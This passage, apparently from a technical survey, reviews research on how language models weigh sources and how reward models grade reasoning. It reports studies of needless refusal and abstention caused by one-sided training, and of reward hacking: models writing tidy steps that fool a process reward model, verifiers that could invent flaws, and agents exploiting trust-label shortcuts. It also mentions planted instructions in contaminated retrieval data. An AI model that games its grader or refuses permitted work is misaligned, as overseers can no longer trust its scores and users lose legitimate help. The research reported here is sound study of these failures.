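The two advantages are equal when $s = (m-b)/(a-b)$, which is one half here. But reinforcement learning also improves recall. If it raises $m$ to 0.80, the advantages are equal at 83% reliable sources, where each is only 0.08. With the original even mix, judgment would then beat ignoring every source by only 0.05. A trainer may therefore have to add reliable sources or harder questions as training goes on.

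A test can have the same flaw as a training set if its sources are always wrong. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told four models that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular option in a multiple-choice question. The option was always wrong. On questions it had answered correctly without the hint, Gemma 4 31B switched to the wrong option 1.3% of the time when the source's stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. The corresponding rates were 7.4% and 9.6% for GPT-5.4, and 27.3% and 25.9% for Qwen3-32B.

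Gemma got 59% of the questions right without hints, close to the model in the example above, so it should usually defer to a source that is right 90% of the time. Ranking these models by how rarely they followed the 90% source would still put Gemma last and GPT-5.4 first. GPT-5.4 may have been more certain of its answers, or it may have given little weight to the stated accuracy. A test in which every hint is wrong can't distinguish these explanations.

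### Training only to resist

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed that one-sided training can go badly wrong. They had two small models argue about trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer that followed from it later in the conversation. They trained models on pairs of replies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. They trained one model only on cases where it should have held its ground, another only on cases where it should have given way, and a third on a balanced mix. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

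| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Adopted misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which every persuasive message is false. The model trained only to resist looks best on that test, but it accepted almost no corrections. It was also no better at keeping right answers, perhaps because some of its training runs produced a model that refused to answer any questions. The tradeoff was clearer in Mistral 7B, where training only to resist raised the share of right answers it kept from 25% to 65% and cut the share of corrections it accepted from 66% to 22%.

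Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether a balanced 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer. The model's own probabilities for the two competing answers predicted its decision 96% of the time. In the terms of Sperber and colleagues, the model had learned vigilance towards the content of a claim but had no opportunity to learn vigilance towards its source, since nothing in the training conversations identified one speaker as more reliable than another. Such a model will reject a true claim that it finds implausible, however reliable the source.

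Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, built a test that makes blanket distrust visible. MIST has 1,000 questions, each in four versions: with no added context, with a hint that points to a plausible wrong answer, with a hint that points to the right answer, and with irrelevant text. The hints take forms such as answer keys, search results, lecture notes and users' opinions. The main measure is the correct-to-wrong flip rate:

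$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number right without context but wrong with the misleading hint}}{\text{number right without context}}$$

The flip rate was 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of those flips may be reasonable. GPT-5.5 flipped on 18% of the questions where the hint came from an answer key, 26% where it came from a retrieved document, and none where the hint was a user's belief. Answer keys are usually right, and a model that isn't sure of its own answer ought to give them some weight.

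To lower the flip rate, Sun and colleagues collected problems where a misleading hint had caused a model to answer incorrectly, and paired each incorrect response with a correct one. Their method, SCOPE, applies DPO to the same pair in all four versions of the problem, in equal proportions. They compared it with DPO on the misleading version alone and with a prompt that warned the model about unreliable context.

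| Model and method | Correct, no context | Correct, misleading hint | Correct, correct hint | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 35.0% |
| Warning only | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 18.3% |
| Misleading version only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| Warning only | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 21.6% |
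| Misleading version only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

After training on misleading hints alone, Llama answered 70.9% of questions correctly with no hint and only 56.4% with a correct one. A model that ignored hints would have scored about the same on both. Llama seems to have learned to treat hinted answers as probably wrong. The training harmed Qwen much less, and each result comes from a single training run. The warning alone achieved most of SCOPE's reduction in flips, but slightly reduced the use of correct hints.

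It is less clear that SCOPE taught either model to tell good hints from bad. The preferred response is the same in all four versions, and wherever possible it is one that the model wrote without any hint. A model could therefore match the preferred responses by ignoring the hints and solving each problem itself. In the earlier example's terms, $m$ is close to 1, and a reliable source can add almost nothing. Correct hints raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.6 points before training and 3.1 after, and Llama's by 9.0 before and 8.0 after. The balanced mix made the models harder to mislead while roughly preserving their use of good hints, which is valuable but falls short of making them better judges of which hints to trust.

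Both studies used preference training on a fixed set of response pairs. The reward arithmetic above applies directly to RLVR, but neither study tested it with RLVR.

### Repeated claims in search results

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty when the model does its own searching, because its searches determine which sources it sees. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) used questions answered by a particular Wikipedia passage. They left that passage in the collection the model searched and added eight paraphrases of a false claim. Qwen2.5-7B switched to the false answer on 58.8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the answer key, it did so on 67.7%. The same training also reduced how often the model abstained when the researchers deleted the evidence for an answer, from 49.2% of the time to 1.4%.

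The model was trained on an ordinary collection of documents, where the first passage to state an answer is usually right. Relying on the first answer fails when copies of a false claim fill the top search results. When the three versions of the model retrieved the original passage, they gave the false answer 25% to 34% of the time with eight copies present, about the same as with one copy. When they never found the passage, they gave the false answer 70% to 85% of the time. So the main problem was that the models stopped searching too early, and a reward for weighing retrieved documents would not have fixed that.

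Yang and colleagues changed the collection as well as the reward. Some training questions come with paraphrases of a false claim, some with the same paraphrases stating the true answer instead, and some with extra copies of the original passage. For other questions, the researchers edited the passage to support a different answer, or deleted it so that the model should abstain. Since the true and false paraphrases differ only in the answer they state, a model can't identify the false ones by their style or by how often they appear, and has to find the original passage.

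This training cut the rate of switching to the false answer to 28.9%, but accuracy with eight false copies rose only from 5.5% to 16.7%. The model also remained poor at judging when to abstain. It abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing, down from 49.2% before training, and on 27.8% when the evidence was present.

The reward may explain some of the needless abstention. It pays 1 for a correct answer if the model has found the original passage, 0.25 for a correct answer if it hasn't, and 1 for abstaining when the passage is missing. Abstaining on an answerable question earns 0, and any other response loses 0.1. A model that has searched without success can't tell whether the passage is missing or buried. Let $d$ be the probability that it is missing. Abstaining then earns $d$ on average, and answering earns at most:

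$$0.25(1-d) - 0.1\,d$$

Abstaining is better whenever $d$ exceeds about 19%, even if the model would always be right when the passage exists. However, in the only run with full reward for answers without the passage, the model abstained just as often when evidence was missing, so the explanation is incomplete.

Even with a good mix and a better reward, the model switched to the false answer 69.4% of the time when it wasn't first trained on example searches. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that turns up in some rollouts, and the untrained model rarely searched past the copies. The examples came from a larger model that had received the names of the articles to look for.

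Training can also mix good and bad evidence in the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval Results* (2026) describes a pool of 1,300 examples that each combine evidence for the right answer with unreliable text, such as outdated information, a wrong summary, planted instructions or passages that encourage needless refusal. A model that rejects the whole prompt also rejects the evidence for the right answer.

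### Reliability labels

Balancing the number of good and bad sources does not help if something else in the data reveals the answer. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) examined fact-checking models that see each piece of evidence with a label rating its source's reliability. Each model must judge whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide. It also states its confidence and whether to search for more evidence.

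The TRUSTSWAP test swaps the "high" and "low" labels without changing the sources' text or names. In one example, the claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members, and two passages from the agency's website gave figures above 5,000. With high labels, a trained 4-billion-parameter model answered "supported" with 95% confidence. With low labels, it answered "not enough information" with 30% to 50% confidence and requested a further search.

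Su and colleagues counted how often the verdict changed when the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap. They compared Qwen3-8B before and after a short GRPO run whose reward covered formatting, correct verdicts and cited evidence, but not the labels. The table gives the results on a set of real-world claims.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed | 10.5% | 15.0% |
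| Switches to or from "not enough information" | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy with original labels | 67.0% | 65.1% |

The total rose in all six combinations of data and prompt they tested. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the changes were small and went in both directions. Veri-R1, the fact-checker that He and colleagues trained to cite the right passages, changed 20.3% of its verdicts on the same claims and up to 50% elsewhere. However, its prompt here differed from the one used in its training.

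The training data contained a shortcut. Every claim with a low-trust source was false, while the true and undecidable claims had only high-trust sources, so a model could earn reward by using the trust label. The results do not fit this shortcut very well, because it should have taught the model to answer "refuted" when trust fell. That would have produced more reversals, but reversals became rarer. In the smaller model, for which Su and colleagues report the direction, most switches involving "not enough information" were towards that verdict. The 8-billion-parameter model also gave that verdict more often after training even with the original labels (26% of the time, up from 16%). It may have become more likely to abstain in general, so that even a weak effect from a label was enough to change its verdict. Repeating the training on data without the shortcut would settle whether the shortcut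 was responsible, but nobody has done this.

Similar patterns can arise by accident. If a trainer invents events for the misleading documents and takes the reliable ones from history, the events unfamiliar to the model will all be invented. A model that learned this pattern would disbelieve true reports of anything that happened after its training data ended. Trainers can prevent this by including true reports of events too recent for the model to recognise.

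Su and colleagues removed the shortcut in their own data by using each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and requiring the same verdict both times. Each version forms its own GRPO group, so the labels no longer predict the reward. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of changed verdicts on the real-world claims fell from 8.9% to 7.8%, with no loss of accuracy. The method clearly reduced changed verdicts in four of the six combinations, by 7% to 35% in relative terms. It also helped when the researchers removed the labels altogether, which the model had not been trained on. The model still adjusted its confidence to the labels about as much as before.

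The gains came from fewer switches involving "not enough information", and reversals were as common as before. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the method had no detectable effect. The rate of changed verdicts fell by 0.36 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.21 to a rise of 1.33. The original learning rate had made the larger model's training unstable, so it was trained at a quarter of that rate, which may have weakened the effect. Explaining the rule in the prompt raised the rate of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the prompt also discouraged firm verdicts based on low-trust sources alone.

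### Should a label change the verdict?

TRUSTSWAP counts every changed verdict as an error because it assumes that labels should affect a model's confidence and its decision to search, but never its verdict. That assumption conflicts with Bayes' rule. Suppose lightning and the boiler room are equally likely initially, a source that is right 80% of the time names the boiler room, and one that is right 60% of the time names lightning. The boiler room then has a probability of 73%. Swapping the two reliabilities lowers that probability to 27%, so the verdict should change too. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, treated a changed answer as evidence of good judgment when they swapped two sources' accuracy histories.

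Su and colleagues point out that most reversals in their smaller model occurred when every high label dropped at once. Since such a drop doesn't favour one source over another, they argue that no weighting of the evidence could justify a reversal. Their argument holds only if the model doesn't favour an answer before seeing the sources. In the earlier example, a model that initially gives lightning a 70% probability should switch to the boiler room when a source that is right 80% of the time names it, and return to lightning if the source turns out to be right only 60% of the time.

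Much of the disagreement disappears once the verdict is read as an answer to the question in the prompt, which is whether the evidence supports the claim. A passage that says ICE removed 5,396 gang members supports the claim that it removed thousands, whoever published the passage, so the source label should make no difference. The label would matter if the question were whether ICE actually removed them. This is the earlier distinction between reporting a document's claim and believing it.

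The strict rule also has a practical argument in its favor: labels can be wrong or out of date, and without the rule, someone who can tamper with them could control the verdicts. But Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible, so they report reversals separately. A service that passes undecided claims to human fact-checkers might count only reversals as errors, and by that standard GRPO improved the 8-billion-parameter model.

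### Conceding less or judging better

The same ambiguity affects a model that argues with its users. If it gives way less often after some change in its training or prompt, it may have become better at recognising bad arguments or merely more stubborn. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. They challenge a model on questions it got right, where the user is wrong, and on questions it got wrong, where the user is right. Let $F$ be the share of wrong users it gives way to and $H$ the share of right users. Then:

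$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity $d'$ is higher when the model gives way more readily to users who are right than to users who are wrong. The bias $c$ is higher when the model is more reluctant to give way to anyone. A model that distrusts everyone equally has a high $c$ and a $d'$ near zero.

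Two versions of GPT-6 were the best of the seven models at telling right users from wrong ones, with $d'$ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to nearly every user. When users cited a textbook, five of the seven models gave in more readily, although they could not consult the book, and four of them became worse at telling right users from wrong ones.

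Basta and colleagues then tried a prompt that told models to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived re-examination. When users claimed authority, Llama had deferred to 97% of those who were wrong and 99% of those who were right. With the new prompt, it deferred to 11% and 38%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often users are wrong. The table shows how often Llama would respond appropriately, meaning that it defers to users who are right and not to those who are wrong.

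| Share of users who are right | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that requires evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 79% |
| 50% | 51% | 64% |
| 80% | 80% | 48% |

A developer who tested only with manipulative users would judge the prompt very successful. In one of the GPT-6 models, it reduced concessions to both kinds of user and did not improve $d'$. These comparisons are weakened because $d'$ depends on both the questions a model gets right and the ones it gets wrong, and the latter are probably harder. The messages also contained no arguments that the model could check, so it could only reconsider the question on its own.

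Agents that act on advice face the same trade-off with more at stake. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks such as choosing a safe code change or avoiding a scam listing, with suggestions from an adviser whose motives the models did not know. Compared with no advice, malicious advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. At those rates, an agent that can't tell advisers apart should listen only if more than about two-thirds of them are helpful. If training on malicious advisers taught the agent to ignore all advice, it would lose the 19.9-point gain from helpful advice.

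The agents could tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate a suggested action before taking it, all six gave helpful suggestions positive ratings on average and malicious ones negative ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues had similarly found that models could partly judge the reliability of news outlets but made little use of that judgment. Robinson and colleagues used their agents' ratings in a program outside the model, which applies Bayesian reasoning to estimate how helpful each adviser is and decides whether the agent should listen to it. This restored performance under malicious advice to about the level without advice and preserved most of the benefit of helpful advice, without changing the models' weights. The experiments covered only 24 tasks.

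## Rewarding the steps of the reasoning

A better mix of sources changes which habits get the most reward on average, but a correct answer reached by luck still gets as much reward as one reached by careful reasoning. Process supervision is meant to distinguish the two by grading the reasoning itself.

Suppose the mill's payroll ledger lists 240 people on the day shift and 160 on the night shift, and 20 people appear on both lists. The mill therefore had 380 workers. A model that has read the ledger writes:

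1. The day shift had 240 workers.
2. The night shift had 140 workers.
3. In total, the mill had 240 + 140 = 380 workers.

The model misreads the ledger in step 2 and fails to account for the people who worked both shifts in step 3. The two errors cancel, so the answer matches the key and earns full reward.

To catch this, a trainer splits the reasoning into steps, often at line breaks, and collects labels that mark the steps in many sample rollouts as correct or incorrect. A process reward model (PRM), usually itself a language model, learns from these labels to score steps in new rollouts. In the kind that *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes, a step's score is the probability the PRM assigns to its being free of error, given the question and the steps so far. The trainer then combines the step scores with the reward for the answer. Palandye,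 Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, use a weighted average:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{steps}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

Here $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of steps that are correct, $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the steps. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the rollout above earns 0.67. A second rollout that reads both lists correctly but does not account for the overlap answers 400 and earns only 0.33, even though it makes half as many errors. The second rollout earns more than the first only when $\lambda$ is above 0.75.

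Averaging also understates how easily a long argument fails. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. Multiplying the step scores instead of averaging them accounts for this, but then one mistakenly low score can ruin the grade of a sound argument.

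### From human labels to automatic ones

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step from that point on counted as incorrect. They trained one reward model on these labels and another only on whether each solution's final answer was right.

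They then measured how often solutions with correct answers contained faulty reasoning. For each row of the table, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and a reward model helped choose one.

| Training | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on scores from the answer-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
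| Human-written solutions, then final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions, then scores from the step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding final answers alone left about three times as much faulty reasoning as the best methods did, while the difference in the final answers themselves was much smaller. But the method in the third row also used final answers as its reward, and it did as well as the one in the fourth. Imitating human-written solutions first, which is a form of process supervision, seems to have mattered more than the later reward. The measurements are also noisy, since the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both annotators had to agree on an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

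The reward model used for the second row was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its scores surprisingly agreed more closely with the human labels for steps. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that this might be specific to their data.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) made the case for step labels more widely known. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), Lightman and colleagues showed that a PRM that checks each step improves mathematical reasoning. They also released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels. Such labels are reliable but expensive, and later researchers have often tried to avoid paying for them.

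A common substitute is to have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and score the step by how often the final answer is correct. A wrong step can still lead to a right answer, a weakness that Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. A model that wrote "140" might recheck the ledger and still reach 380, and the misreading would then get a good score.

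ProcessBench tests whether graders can find the first error in a mathematical solution or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score, out of 100, combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K scores 56.5, and two early PRMs trained on automatic labels score 27 and 29. General-purpose models can now beat all three without such training. GPT-5.4 scores 79.4 when prompted to check the steps. Researchers have also extended PRMs to science and medicine, and *BioPRM* (2026) trains one to check the steps of biological laboratory protocols.

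### A grader for the grader

Mathematical proofs have no final number to check, so a trainer has to grade the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to do this without a reference solution. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier listed the problems it found in a proof and then scored it. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

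A verifier could still earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and inventing a flaw to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final ratings, so some of the rise may reflect analyses fitted to what it rates highly.

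The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. If it follows the required format, its reward is:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $m$ is the rating of its self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the model admits and correctly explains the flaw, and nothing if the model calls the proof complete. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so admitting failure never pays better than succeeding.

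As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues then had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws the verifier reported. In the last two rounds of training, these labels entirely replaced human ones. The finished model, using a large amount of computation per problem, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so this result does not depend on the model's own verifier.

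### Learning to judge steps from answers

A later training method builds on the surprising result of the 2022 experiment. Fan and colleagues give a judge a problem and a solution it didn't write. The judge writes out its thinking, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the solution's outcome is correct. The reward depends only on that last prediction. Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, a correct prediction also reinforces the thinking and the step labels that came before it.

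After training on only 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. Its accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1% on tasks in which an agent uses tools over several turns. The gains were smallest on HotpotQA, the agent task closest to weighing documents, where two judges improved by 0.8 points each and a third got 3.2 points worse.

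A lower bound derived in the same work helps explain the difference. Let $Z$ be the judge's written thinking, $Y$ the true labels of the steps, $D$ whether the solution is correct, and $K$ what the judge can tell before it starts thinking. If the judge's prediction is wrong with probability $P_e$, then:

$$I(Z; Y \mid K) \;\ge\; H(D \mid K) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, K)$$

The left side is the information the thinking contains about which steps are valid. On the right, the first term is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, the second is the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain even if the judge knew exactly which steps were valid.

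In mathematics, the last term of the bound is close to zero. If half the solutions are correct and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, its thinking must contain at least 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits of information about the steps. Suppose instead that the questions involve conflicting sources, and that sound reasoning reaches the right answer 80% of the time and unsound reasoning 20%. Knowing which solutions are sound then leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, and even a perfect judge of soundness would predict the outcome wrongly 20% of the time. The bound becomes 1 − 0.72 − 0.72, or −0.44, so the reward no longer requires the judge to assess the steps, though it might still learn to.

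Shortcuts can appear even in mathematics. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, it quickly improved at predicting outcomes, but its step labels got better only briefly and then got worse. A version of the model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not have this problem.

### Why weighing sources is harder to grade

Competent readers can usually agree on whether a step in a proof follows from the earlier steps. A step such as "The family had an insurance claim, so I will give the memoir less weight" is harder to grade, because the observation is accurate and relevant but the step could still discount the memoir too much or too little. *PRO-Step* adds that when a model retrieves documents, a grader has to check both whether a step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it.

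*VersaPRM* (2025) offers a workable standard for subjects outside mathematics. A good step must be correct, easy to verify, appropriate to what came before, and a reasonable direction to take, even if that direction turns out to be wrong. The last condition would protect the model that trusted the factory inspector's return and was misled by a copying error. The requirement that a step be easy to verify is more of a problem, because the standard marks a step as bad if checking it takes extensive effort, as it might to find out whether an inspector had ties to a mill owner in 1911.

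Automatic labels have the opposite problem. Suppose a model generates many continuations from the sentence "An inspector's return is usually the better record". Nearly all of them give the inspector's figure, which is wrong in this case, so a sensible step scores near zero. "I will take the middle figure" scores near one. A PRM trained on thousands of questions would average out some of this luck, and the theorem favouring outcome rewards also relies on averages. But averaging only helps with considerations that recur often enough.

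The problem gets worse as the reasoning gets longer. Emadi proves that, under his model of a multi-stage process, the information a final result contains about an early step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in between. If each later step preserves at most 85% of the signal, the result retains at most about 20% of the signal from a decision made 10 steps before the end, and less than 1% from one made 30 steps before. This could affect a search agent, which may decide which of two sources to pursue long before it answers.

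### Grading the use of several sources

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to divide a judgment about retrieved evidence into steps. It instead grades the finished answer with a fixed series of questions about how the answer uses the documents. The grader stops at the first question the answer fails and uses that question's number as the label. An answer that fails none of them is labeled 7.

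They first applied the checks to 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had already passed a correctness test. A third of the answers cited several web pages that all relied on a single origin, like the newspaper in the earlier example that repeated the first source's account of the fire. Another 12.5% overlooked a conflict between their sources. Only five answers recognised a conflict and handled it well enough to pass every check.

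Natural answers therefore provided little material for teaching a grader about conflicts. The researchers made more by adding documents to real search results and rewriting the answers. After training, a grader with 4 billion parameters gave the exact label 84% of the time, up from 38%. The researchers then used this grader to train a search agent with GRPO, converting its label $y$ to a reward of $(y-1)/6$. The search results were fixed, so the agent could learn only to write better answers from them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not supplied the reward, graded the agent's answers to 512 questions before and after training.

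| Label | First failure in the answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No citation to a relevant document | 36% | 4% |
| 2 | Only one supporting source | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | Several sources with one origin | 24% | 34% |
| 4 | A conflict that the answer ignores | 12% | 21% |
| 5 | A misstated consensus, or a conflict not traced to its sources | 10% | 24% |
| 6 | Poor weighing of the conflicting sources | 4% | 6% |
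| 7 | None | 5% | 10% |

The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of the improvement came from answers that now included a relevant citation. Among answers with at least one relevant citation, the mean rose only from 3.88 to 4.32, though the two means cover different sets of answers. Full passes doubled but remained rare.

If all the support in the search results comes from one origin, an honest answer can get at most a 3, and the agent can get a higher label only by passing off copies as independent reports. Zhao, Hao and colleagues stress that their labels measure how an answer uses its documents and cannot show whether it is true. Their reward included no term for correctness, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent became more accurate. They recommend using the grader alongside a check of the answer.

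### Right answers with missing reasons

A grader that scores each written step can miss a reason that the model never wrote down. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in decisions governed by written rules, such as whether a contract permits something. In one example, two responses correctly reject an insurance claim. The first rejects it because of a missed deadline, although a valid waiver excused the delay. The second recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover the loss. Only the second has a complete warrant, meaning it states all the grounds the decision requires and gets them right.

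To judge completeness, a language model extracts the claims from a response without seeing the reference answer. A program then checks whether the response applied the required rules, judged each condition correctly, supported those judgments with evidence, combined the judgments properly and reached the right decision. A response can fail for leaving out a required step even if every sentence in it is true.

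Across six models, an average of 40.2% of correct answers had incomplete warrants, ranging from 25% for Qwen3.5-27B to 77% for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. These rates may be somewhat too high, because in a review of 360 responses the program recognised only 78.5% of those that people considered complete. The standard is also strict, because a response may contain enough to justify its decision and still omit something the reference requires.

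Other models are poor at detecting the omissions. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored a mixture of right and wrong answers, it distinguished complete from incomplete warrants with an AUROC of 0.70. Among correct answers alone, its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. Most of its apparent skill therefore came from identifying wrong answers, which always have incomplete warrants. The best of 17 existing graders reached 0.58 on correct answers.

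Zhao, Xu and colleagues then trained two reward models that took the same responses as input, one on correctness labels and the other on warrant labels. On correct answers, the correctness-trained model had an AUROC of 0.59 and the warrant-trained model 0.69. Choosing among 16 responses with the warrant-trained model produced complete warrants 60.7% of the time, only slightly more than the 59.5% with the correctness-trained model. The researchers did not use either model as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy could have exploited its mistakes.

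### Reasoning written for the grader

Good presentation can raise the score a PRM gives to a reasoning step, but it cannot affect the result of the checking program in RLVR. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step graders bring back the opportunities for gaming that RLVR removed by replacing learned answer judges with programs.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) observed this in *VeriGate*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics using only the product of a PRM's step scores as the reward. The scores rose quickly while the number of correct answers hardly changed. In one response, the model set out a geometry problem in tidy numbered steps and received a high score despite a basic error and a wrong answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it solved 14%, compared with 40% after ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way lost less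 than a point.

Scoring responses with a second PRM can expose such gaming. On a set of hard problems, the responses of a model trained on the PRM's scores averaged 0.51 from that PRM but only 0.03 from another. The responses of a model trained with more limited use of the same PRM averaged 0.20 from the first PRM and 0.14 from the second. The two models answered about the same share of problems correctly, so a trainer who looked only at the first PRM's scores would have chosen the wrong model.

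Graders can also pick up biases from their training data. In an early version of the multi-source data, about 81% of the answers that weighed a conflict badly also used emphatic or absolute language. A grader could have learned to penalise a confident tone instead of poor judgment, and an agent trained on its scores could then have received higher rewards by sounding modest. Zhao, Hao and colleagues rewrote the examples in a neutral tone to prevent this.

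Replacing the PRM with a program still leaves some problems. Palandye and colleagues trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on school mathematics, using a program that compared each calculation with a reference solution. The table shows the model's accuracy on the full test and the share of its reasoning that GPT-4o judged valid on 45 questions.

| Weight on steps | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
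|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding only the steps produced the most correct answers and the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract describes that reward as improving reasoning. The model's solutions were much longer than the reference solutions and contained repeated steps and contradictions, despite a penalty for excessive length. Giving the answer a weight of only 0.1 seems to have prevented most of these problems. But each row comes from a single training run, and 45 questions are too few to measure validity precisely.

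A more basic limitation is that any reward for written reasoning can improve the explanation without changing how the model reaches its answer.

### Combining step scores with a checked answer

One response to gaming is to limit when the PRM is used. VeriGate applies the ordinary GRPO update to groups that contain both right and wrong answers. It uses the PRM's scores only when every rollout is wrong, because GRPO alone would then provide no training signal. The 7-billion-parameter model got every rollout wrong on 42% of the problems in one mathematics training set before it had trained on them.

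For those groups, Agrawal and colleagues credit step $j$ of rollout $i$ with its own score and the scores of all later steps, much as *DeepSeekMath* did:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad \hat{A}_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, $S_i$ is the number of steps, and $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sums across the group. A stylistic trick that raises every sum by the same amount doesn't change the advantages. But a trick that raises the score of every step adds more to sums with more steps, so long-winded reasoning could still benefit.

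The smaller model averaged 27.8% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.8% after ordinary GRPO. The larger model averaged 43.6%, compared with 42.0% after ordinary GRPO. Without the restriction on when to use the PRM, the smaller model's score on MATH-500 fell from 42% to 34%.

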